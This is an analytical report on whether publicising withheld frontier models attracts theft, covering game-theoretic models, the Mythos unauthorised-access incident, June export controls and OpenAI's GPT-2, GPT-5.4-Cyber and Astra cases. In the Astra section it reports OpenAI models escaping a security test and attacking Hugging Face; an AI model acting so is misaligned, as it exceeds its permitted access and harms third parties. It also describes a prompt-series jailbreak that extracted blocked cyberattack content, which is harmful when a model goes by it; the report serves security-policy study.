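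Their estimates for individual models show why giving both sides a better model can make things worse. If both have Claude Opus 4.6, the average waits add up to about 12 weeks for the adversary to get a working exploit and 13 for the defender to ship a patch. If both have Mythos Preview, the adversary needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. Both are faster, but the adversary's lead grows, and users still take just as long to install patches. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender ships a patch in about 10 weeks, while the adversary, with Opus 4.6, still needs about 12.

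Unlike this arithmetic, the full game includes the players' choices. When both sides always got the newest model, Landolt and colleagues found that attacks became about a quarter more frequent between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the defender was hardly better off overall. In the case closest to Anthropic's decision, with two flaws, the company did best by giving defenders the model 24 weeks early. Attacks were then about a fifth less frequent than under an immediate public release.

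Landolt and colleagues used language models to estimate the chance of success at each step. They had GPT-5.1 simulate five experts, including a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. They gave these experts results from hacking and programming tests, along with each model's safety documentation, and asked for estimates for five models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. To allow for disagreement, they drew 150 sets of values for each change from one model to the next and solved the game again for each set. In 80% to 95% of draws, the company's equilibrium choice (its best policy given how the others would respond) was early release to defenders. The 95% figure was for the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

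Five personas on one language model share the same training and probably many of the same errors, so the spread of their answers may understate the real uncertainty in that percentage. The draws also varied only these estimates, not the structure of the game. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a company, so they tried a range of values and picked one for the main results. Early release stayed best across that range, but its ideal length was much less stable, falling from 24 weeks to 12 with one flaw instead of two. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available nine weeks after the announcement, but with safeguards, so adversaries did not get everything the defenders had.

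The result supports giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't show whether to tell the public about it. The game leaves out the adversary's effort to steal the model, so it treats a secret programme and a well-publicised one identically. In both cases, the adversary stays one generation behind until the window ends. At Commey's illustrative rates, the adversary would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute during a 24-week window if the company kept quiet, and about 48% if an announcement raised its rate of finding one by half. Both chances are large enough that the benefit of a real window would probably be smaller than in the game.

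### Attackers who choose among targets

So far the attacker has had only one AI model to target. Critics of the Mythos announcement worry that it made Anthropic stand out among many possible targets, and terrorism researchers have modelled how attackers choose in a similar situation. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) lets an attacker divide its effort among targets after seeing how well the defender has protected them.

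In one example, the attacker values damage to one target at 100 and damage to another at 3,000, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. If only the first target existed, the attacker would put one unit of effort into attacking it. When both are available, the attacker puts five units into the second and none into the first, so the presence of the much more attractive target completely protects the less attractive one.

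An announcement could similarly draw thieves away from other AI companies. Some of the additional attempts on the company that made it would then replace attempts on others, so the rise in attacks on that company could overstate the rise in attacks overall. The company would still face more attacks, and everyone is worse off if thieves give up on a mediocre model to go after a dangerous one. The effect also depends on attackers having to choose between targets. When Zhuang and Bier assumed that each unit of effort cost the same, the attacker treated every target separately. A well-funded intelligence service may be close to that position, but a small criminal group usually is not.

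Counts of attacks also need careful reading because, in their model, stronger defences can make an attacker try harder, up to a point, if the target is valuable enough. In an example where the attacker values the target at 500, raising the defence from zero to 11.5 units roughly doubles the attacker's effort, from about 6 units to 12.5, but the chance of damage falls from 8.6% to 5%. A company that announced a model and improved its security at the same time could therefore see more determined attacks while becoming safer.

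Zhuang and Bier also proved that, if the attacker has a single best response, the defender does at least as well by advertising its defences as by hiding them. In *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009) concluded that well-protected computer systems can deter attackers who want money by showing how well protected they are, because such attackers prefer easier victims. Both results are about advertising defences, and Zhuang and Bier's model assumes that the attacker already knows what each target is worth, so neither shows that it is safe to advertise a target's value.

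Secrecy does better when the attacker is unsure of a target's value. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) models a defender whose target is worth either 10 or 20, and an attacker who knows only that the lower value is more likely. In one case, a defender with the less valuable target hid its defences, while one with the more valuable target disclosed them. The attacker could then tell them apart and left the less valuable target alone in the next period. This happened only when the cost of attack was in a middle range, because the attacker always attacked at lower costs and never attacked at higher ones.

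This result gives the critics little support, because the defender's silence protected it by letting attackers correctly infer that it had little to steal. A company with a dangerous model wants its silence to mislead attackers, which is unlikely to work if it is already known as a leading developer. Zhuang and colleagues also found that secrecy and deception were rarely the best strategies in their formal model, though they suspected that real attackers are less rational than those in the model.

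### Leaks from approved users

All these models leave out things that could change the answer. Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a single event, such as a rival publishing its weights, could help both on the same day. Neither Commey nor Landolt and colleagues account for the company changing its security in response to an announcement. The answer also depends on quantities that no one has measured, including how long adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

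The most serious omission is leakage from the selected recipients. Commey says the model excludes it, and in *The Oracle's Gambit* nothing leaks before the window ends. Yet a defender-first programme has to give outsiders access, and the people who gained access to Mythos in April did so through one of Anthropic's vendors.

A rough extension of the six-month example shows how much leakage through partners could matter. Suppose there are fifty partners and each has a 2% chance per year of letting the adversary in. The chance that at least one does so within a year is then 64%, and the adversary's rate rises by about 1.0. The defenders' chance of finishing first falls from 52% to 44% if the company keeps quiet and from 69% to 60% if it announces the model. The drop is about the same under both policies because the company shares the model with the same partners either way. To avoid it, the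 company would have to share with fewer partners or require better security from them, whatever it told the public.

Publicity could still make leaks more likely, especially if the company names its partners. If an announcement made each partner four times as likely to leak, the defenders' chance would drop to 42%, and silence would be slightly better even if the announcement doubled the defenders' speed. A company that wants to warn the public but is unsure of its partners' security therefore has good reason not to name them.

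The extension probably exaggerates the damage from each leak. In it, any leak gives the adversary the capability permanently, but a borrowed account works only until the company closes it.

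## The Mythos case: what happened after the announcement

The best-documented incident after the announcement involved people using someone else's access to the model. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Rachel Metz reported for Bloomberg News that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Metz had seen documents and spoken to a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

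The forum was a Discord channel whose members gather information about AI models that companies haven't released. They got into Mythos Preview by combining the access of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors with information from an earlier leak at another company, and then used the model regularly. The AI news site The Decoder reports that, by their own account, they stuck to harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

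The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to the model, but it doesn't show what they had asked the model to do in the previous two weeks. The public has only the group's word for that. Anthropic could check their account against its logs, but it has not published what the logs contain.

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment. The investigation had barely begun, so this statement is weaker than a finding that nothing else was affected. It is consistent with the other details, though, because people using a contractor's access had no obvious way to reach the weights.

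It is less clear how the access ended. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, reports that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic cut it off. The announcement and Metz's story were exactly two weeks apart, so someone may have worked out the figure from those dates. If the figure is right, Anthropic cut off the access at about the time journalists told it about the group, and its own monitoring had not stopped the group before then.

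### Did the announcement cause the breach?

The timing is the critics' main evidence. Anthropic had opened an early version of the model to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If the group had got in on a random day in that period, the chance of it being 7 April, the day of the announcement, would have been only about one in forty. The group was also deliberately seeking access, since it tried several strategies before one worked, according to VKTR, a trade publication on AI.

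But more than publicity may have changed on 7 April. Anthropic launched its partner programme that day, and if it also gave the model to more contractors or organisations, there were more ways to gain access to it. Some partners had already been using the model for weeks, which counts a little against this explanation. Whether the vendor in question had it before 7 April is not public.

The speed of the break-in also suggests that the group had prepared. If it had first heard of Mythos on 7 April, it would have had only hours to try several approaches and find one that worked. One member already had a contractor's access, and the group may have known the model's name since the leak in March. Its members were probably ready to try to get into whatever Anthropic produced next.

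Bloomberg's source said the group also had access to a number of other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had presumably said nothing in public about those models, since Mythos Preview was the first it had announced while declining to sell it. If the source was right, Anthropic's silence about the other models did not keep the group from accessing them.

This is a rare report of an intrusion into unannounced models, and it probably became public only because the same people had also accessed a famous one. However, the claim comes from one unnamed person and, unlike the access to Mythos, does not seem to have been publicly demonstrated.

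The announcement probably affected when the group got into Mythos, and perhaps how hard its members tried that day, but they would probably have gone after Anthropic's unreleased models anyway. The channel's messages could settle this. If members were already discussing in late March how to reach Mythos, the announcement did little, but the critics have a much better case if nobody mentioned it until the afternoon of 7 April.

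### Too many people with access

David Lindner, the security executive who suspected that China had already breached Mythos, had a simpler explanation for the leak. He said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that although Anthropic had limited the model to a few dozen companies, thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He said a leak "was bound to happen" and that each added organisation made one more likely.

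Some invented numbers show how much the size of the group could matter. Suppose 3,000 people have access, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during the first two weeks. The chance that at least one of them does is 26%. With 300 people it is 3%, and publicity would have to make each person ten times as likely to leak to raise it to 26% again. An announcement could plausibly make people somewhat more likely to show a friend the model everyone is talking about, but a tenfold increase is harder to believe.

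Lindner's explanation doesn't quite fit what happened. He was talking about employees of the partner companies, while press accounts describe the group's member as working for a contractor of Anthropic. A company that never shared a model with partners would still have contractors, who might test it, label data for it or maintain the systems it runs on. Anthropic did not say in its statement what this vendor did or whether it had Mythos because of Project Glasswing.

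Lindner still seems right that the number of people with access matters more than the number who have read about the model. If the contractor had access for reasons unrelated to the partners, sharing the model with fifty organisations didn't cause this breach any more than announcing it did. The contractor could have let the same friends in while Anthropic was keeping the model secret. The group's access to other models suggests that something like that may have happened already.

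Nobody appears to have traced an attack to the group. The breach embarrassed a company that had just asked to be trusted with a dangerous model, but its only other known results were some websites and an investigation.

### A request from a Chinese think tank

In April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos at a conference in Singapore, and Anthropic refused, Dustin Volz, Julian Barnes and colleagues reported in The New York Times on 12 May. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the government was involved.

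The officials and the embassy both had obvious motives for their accounts, and neither seems to have offered public evidence. Under either account, somebody from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve had tried to obtain the model. An open request still counts as an attempt, even if it is legal and easy to make.

The request is also the event in which publicity most clearly played a part. The announcement had revealed that the model existed and that Anthropic was granting access to approved organisations. If the company had briefed its partners in private, the request would probably not have come in April. But the request led only to a refusal, and if anything, Anthropic and the US government gained from it, because they learned who was interested.

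The request is also evidence, though only weak evidence, against Lindner's suspicion that China had already breached Mythos, because a government that had stolen the weights would have little need to ask for an account. Whoever sent the message, if anyone did, may not have known what the country's spies had, and a government that had stolen the model might ask for an account anyway to hide the theft.

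Later signs from China point the same way. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that Chinese officials were privately worried about a model they could not get, and feared that it could become an offensive cyber weapon. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote in a Chinese government journal that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. These are the worries of people who expect to be targets. But an intelligence chief would say the same things in public if his ministry had a copy, so Chen's article is weak evidence about theft.

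Chen's article shows that Mythos had the attention of the head of China's intelligence service. Publicity from the announcement may have contributed, but he wrote five months later. By then the public had been using a version of the model for most of the summer, and the US government had briefly banned foreigners from using it, either of which could have caught his attention. He also listed Mythos alongside a competitor's model, in an article whose first warning about AI concerned threats to political security. This looks more like concern about AI hacking in general than interest in one company's secret.

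### The June export controls

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday 9 June and withdrew it by the end of that Friday. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it had to disable both models for everyone.

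The official reason was national security. Anthropic said the authorities had not identified specific concerns, but that it understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects the details that came out through the press. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to block. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials about it on the Thursday.

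Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had earlier accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat.

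Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon findings, described them in fairly mild terms. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) that the prompts produced output that could help someone find vulnerabilities, along with test scripts that could be turned into a demonstration of an attack. Anthropic warned that recalling models over findings like these would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

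The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of "trusted" American organisations. The group had more than 100 members, including many of the country's largest companies, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the restrictions on both models. The company began restoring general access the next day.

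The controls are weak evidence on whether announcements invite theft. Their immediate cause was a weakness that researchers at Amazon, which worked closely with Anthropic, found in a model that anyone could buy. No thief was involved, and Anthropic was no longer withholding the model from the public. Amazon's researchers could have found the same weakness if Anthropic had never announced Mythos Preview in April and had simply released Fable 5 in June.

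The April announcement may have affected how strongly the government reacted, though, which is a drawback of publicity separate from the risk of theft. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials and the public that models of this class were dangerous. When someone then showed that the safeguards could be bypassed, the company was in a poor position to call the problem minor, a point Sacks made. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

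### Did a China-linked group get in?

The day after the order, the news site Semafor published *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Citing one person familiar with the matter, it reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear how the White House had learned of the suspected access, which organisation was responsible or how it had got in.

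Accounts differ even on which model the group supposedly reached. Albergotti wrote that it was Mythos. Nolan, summarising Semafor's reporting a day later, wrote that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found, which would mean the model was Fable 5. Careless naming may explain some of this, since the two products are the same underlying model. The Washington Examiner reported that Amazon's researchers jailbroke Mythos 5, while most other accounts say Fable 5.

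The difference matters for the critics' claim. If a Chinese group broke into the restricted model, that would be the most serious known consequence of the Mythos programme, and it would be reasonable to ask whether the publicity had attracted them. If they instead used a jailbreak on Fable 5, they misused a product that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic doesn't allow access from within China, but getting round that rule is much easier than breaking into a closed programme. A jailbreak would be an argument against releasing the model, not against announcing that it was withheld.

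A third, more specific account appeared on 15 June. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, the Washington Post cited two anonymous White House officials in reporting that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks. In this account, Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling the authorities. While checking the additional names, officials found a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links with China.

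Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that it was one of the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June, and that the White House had the company's access revoked a few days before the export controls. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported for the South Korean news site iNews24 that SK Telecom denied any connection with China, and that the other two Korean carriers, KT and LG Uplus, said they knew of nothing unusual.

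SK Telecom's known ties to China look limited. An undated analysis by FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lists a former joint venture, a $1 billion investment involving the state-owned carrier China Unicom that ended years ago, a remaining stake worth about $17 million and some small operations in China. In 2025 SK Telecom had discovered a breach of its systems that investigators connected to suspected Chinese state hackers. More worryingly, those hackers might have used the company's account without its knowledge. But SK Telecom had Mythos for only about a week, and it was already repairing the damage from the breach. Using public sources, FutureSearch put the chance that any China-linked organisation got meaningful access before 12 June at about 20%, though classified information could change that estimate completely.

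Anthropic's denial is narrow. Its spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Only days earlier, according to Wired, the White House had ordered the company to cut off a partner, SK Telecom, over alleged ties to China. The denial and Wired's report can both be true, since that order belonged to a separate set of conversations. Officials may also have had another suspicion that they never shared with the company.

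Politics makes these claims harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order. Still, some officials had reason to present the company as careless, and Anthropic, which had just filed to go public, had reason to play the danger down. The espionage claim also rests on a single anonymous source, which would be weak evidence even without the dispute.

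No public confirmation seems to have followed. The government dropped the controls within three weeks, which would make more sense if it had only had doubts about one partner and had resolved them than if it had proof that China was still using the models. None of these accounts mentions stolen weights. Albergotti raised the possibility that China could copy the model by distillation, but Anthropic could check its records of partners' activity for signs of that.

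If SK Telecom's access was all that happened, nobody broke in. Anthropic invited a company to use the model, and the government objected to the choice. The announcement may have helped bring SK Telecom into the programme, since companies can more easily join a programme they have heard of. But the risk came from sharing the model with some 150 more organisations in a month, and if Anthropic had recruited them in secret, fewer outsiders could have objected.

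The table rates how certain each event is and compares it with the four links in the critics' argument: (1) the announcement told attackers something new, (2) they tried harder because of it, (3) more of them succeeded, and (4) this caused harm that would not otherwise have happened.

| Event | How certain | Bearing on the four links |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members use Mythos Preview from 7 April | High that it happened, given the live demonstration. What they did with it rests on their word | Some support for 2, from the timing. Unclear on 3, since the contractor's access did not depend on publicity. No known harm, so nothing for 4 |
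| The same group has other unreleased Anthropic models | Low to moderate, with one unnamed source | Counts against 2 and 3, because silence had not protected those models |
| Think-tank member asks for access in April | Fairly high for the request and refusal. Beijing's role is disputed | Supports 1 and 2. Fails at 3, because Anthropic refused |
| White House has SK Telecom's access revoked in early June | Fairly high for the revocation. The alleged ties to China are disputed | Little on any link, since Anthropic had approved the access |
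| China-linked group reaches Mythos or jailbreaks Fable 5 | Low, with one anonymous source and conflicting accounts | Could support 3 if it was the restricted model and publicity played a part. Irrelevant to withholding if it was Fable 5 |
| Export controls, 12 to 30 June | Certain. The reasons behind them are disputed | None directly, since the immediate cause was a jailbreak of a model on general sale |

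## Other models that were announced and held back

If warnings about dangerous models attract intruders, models other than Mythos should have had intruders too. The other well-known cases all come from OpenAI. It held back GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber and the most dangerous abilities of Astra. There seem to be no public reports of anyone stealing these models, though students built their own versions of GPT-2.

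### GPT-2 and the forums

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). The larger models generally wrote more coherent text. OpenAI published only the smallest at first because it worried that people would use the others to write fake news, impersonate people in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million one in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues call this a staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The delays gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each size before publishing a larger one.

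After November anyone could download the full weights, so nobody needed to steal them. Before that, four research groups had studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI, which gave each group the models themselves, a secure interface to them, or both. A copy on a university's computers would probably have been easier to steal than one on OpenAI's servers, but no such theft is publicly known.

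OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they had done so. Solaiman and colleagues believe media attention after the announcement caused the discussion, which had declined by the middle of May. The people involved understood little about machine learning, and later monitoring found no indication that they had the means or plans to act. By November OpenAI had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody had posted code or documentation for it.

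This is fairly direct evidence that announcing a model can attract malicious interest, though the interest seems to have been shallow and mostly gone within three months. The discussions are weak evidence about theft, because these people were interested in using GPT-2 and could download a small version for free. They may have lost interest because they tried the small model and found it disappointing.

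The monitoring could not reveal much about skilled attackers, who don't usually plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI was also assessing the results of its own decision, but it had published the full model by the time it reported them, so it had some reason to look for problems.

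### Students who built their own

Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University separately replicated GPT-2. In Munich, Connor Leahy planned to publish his version but changed his mind after discussing it with researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

Withholding probably helped prompt the Brown release. If OpenAI had published the full model in February, the students would have had nothing to demonstrate. It is less clear whether withholding prompted them to train the replica, because researchers often reproduce important results. Other groups were building similar models for their own reasons. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence trained a model called GROVER to write fake news so they could study how to detect it, and Salesforce released CTRL, which gave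 users more control over the text.

These groups trained their own models using published ideas and stole nothing, so better security at OpenAI could not have stopped them. OpenAI could have made replication harder only by publishing less about its method. In Bostrom's terms, replication results from an idea hazard, whereas the critics of the Mythos announcement worry about people taking the model itself.

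A model that is easy to replicate can be less attractive to steal. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work for GPT-2, since motivated people could reproduce it whatever OpenAI did. That conclusion was reasonable for GPT-2, which students could rebuild within nine months, but it applies much less to a model like Mythos. Few organisations could afford to train such a model, so a thief would save far more by stealing it.

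From August, a thief would also have gained little by stealing the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding, because the 774-million-parameter version was nearly as good and anyone could download it. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who took part in OpenAI's research, showed people fake news stories chosen from the models' best output. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and stories from the two larger models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. In a follow-up with less human selection, the full model's improvement over the 774-million model was smaller than the 774-million model's improvement over the 355-million one.

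In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak happened without a warning that the model was too dangerous to release, since Stability AI was already preparing to give it away.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber

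OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026, a week after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a variant of the already widely available GPT-5.4, trained to refuse fewer requests for security work. It could also help defenders analyse compiled software without its source code.

OpenAI reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers of its access programme, which it planned to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Users had to prove their identity and satisfy OpenAI that they were defenders. A few hundred users would get the model first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers whose arrangements prevented it from seeing how they used the model.

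OpenAI talked mainly about widening access, a very different tone from Anthropic's. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A hobbyist who read about GPT-5.4-Cyber learned how to apply for it, whereas applying for Mythos was mostly pointless. OpenAI later named some of the organisations using GPT-5.4-Cyber, including US Bank and the security company Zscaler, and gave access to government evaluators in the United States and Britain. A successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in a limited preview on 7 May, which OpenAI announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

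No attempt to get GPT-5.4-Cyber without approval seems to have become public. The calmer announcement may be one reason, but the model was also less worth stealing. Much of the difference from GPT-5.4 was that it refused fewer requests, and an outsider could try to get the same answers by jailbreaking the ordinary model. A spy able to steal the ordinary model's weights could retrain it to remove the refusals. The calmer tone did not prevent OpenAI's cyber models from attracting attention. When China's intelligence chief wrote about American AI and hacking in September, he named GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside Mythos.

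### Astra

OpenAI's warning about Astra was much closer to Anthropic's about Mythos. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

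OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of its Astra model, citing the model's cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It told Axios first, saying it wanted to be transparent with the public and with security experts (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Less than four months earlier, its chief executive had called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

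The same post listed new protections, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, more monitoring, and stronger security and encryption for the weights. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

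In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter security to both this incident and Astra. Many of the new controls were meant to stop a model from escaping, but they should also hinder thieves. A thief has to move a very large file out over a network, and OpenAI was cutting higher-risk work off from the internet.

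OpenAI can be criticised for announcing the danger before it had finished the defences, when it could have waited and announced both together. On 7 August it was still putting the controls in place, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because they had not met the new requirements. A spy could learn from the first post that the model was unusually valuable and that its protection was unfinished. In OpenAI's favour, the pause reduced the number of places where Astra was running, and a company that stops work on its most important model may struggle to keep the reason secret.

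OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the critical rating. In one expert test, Astra built a series of exploits that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. In a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it also found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

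Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI therefore published no list of partners that foreign spies could use, whereas Anthropic had published one in April.

OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Businesses got it first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers would follow. The standard version refuses the more advanced security tasks, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, according to eWeek's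 *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, and then restricted certain uses of it, much as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Anyone who only wanted to try Astra had little reason to break in, because OpenAI had called it an upcoming model from the start.

OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September mention no attempt by outsiders to obtain Astra, and none seems to have become public since. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to disclose an attempt just before a launch.

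### The recording device at OpenAI

The closest thing to a known espionage case at OpenAI in these months is the FBI's arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October 2026. He had worked at the company since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and the company's technical progress.

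OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired him. While the FBI was still investigating, the company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

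On 6 November Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). Prosecutors had earlier persuaded a judge to hold him as a flight risk, partly by pointing to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The same judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

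The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) includes both positions in its summary of CNBC's reporting.

None of these accounts links the case to the Astra announcements. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, spoke of recording conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology" and did not name a model. Someone installed the recorder about seven weeks after the first warning about Astra, but the model had been released more than three weeks before that.

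The alleged Saudi contacts also began before the warning. Prosecutors said the royal had been in touch with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026, trying to recruit him for a new AI project in Saudi Arabia, and they quoted a message from May. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays these details from WIRED. The job offer shows that someone abroad was interested in an OpenAI engineer before the company had said anything about Astra, though it is not evidence of spying.

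Even if prosecutors prove espionage, the announcement may have had little to do with it, since employees can learn about a model without reading the news. Nobody has produced evidence of a buyer the publicity might have attracted. A recorder in a meeting room is also a poor way to steal weights, though it could pick up plans or talk about who had access to the weights.

### Four cases side by side

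| Model | Main danger | What the company told the public | Access while held back | Known attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Convincing fake text in bulk | Full model too risky to publish yet, with smaller ones free to download | Four research partners | Forum talk of misuse and two replications, but no known theft |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Finding flaws and building exploits | Too dangerous for general release, with some partners named | About fifty organisations, perhaps thousands of people | Unauthorised use by a private forum, and a refused request from a Chinese think tank |
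| GPT-5.4-Cyber (2026) | Fewer refusals of security work | A tool for vetted defenders, with access due to widen | A few hundred users at first | None known |
| Astra (2026) | Exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems | "Critical" capability, with release to follow and testers not named | OpenAI's staff, then a small group of testers for the advanced features | None known |

Astra and Mythos are the closest match, since both companies prominently warned that their model was exceptionally good at hacking. Mythos is the only one of the two that outsiders are known to have broken into. If publicity were enough to cause a break-in, Astra would probably have had one too.

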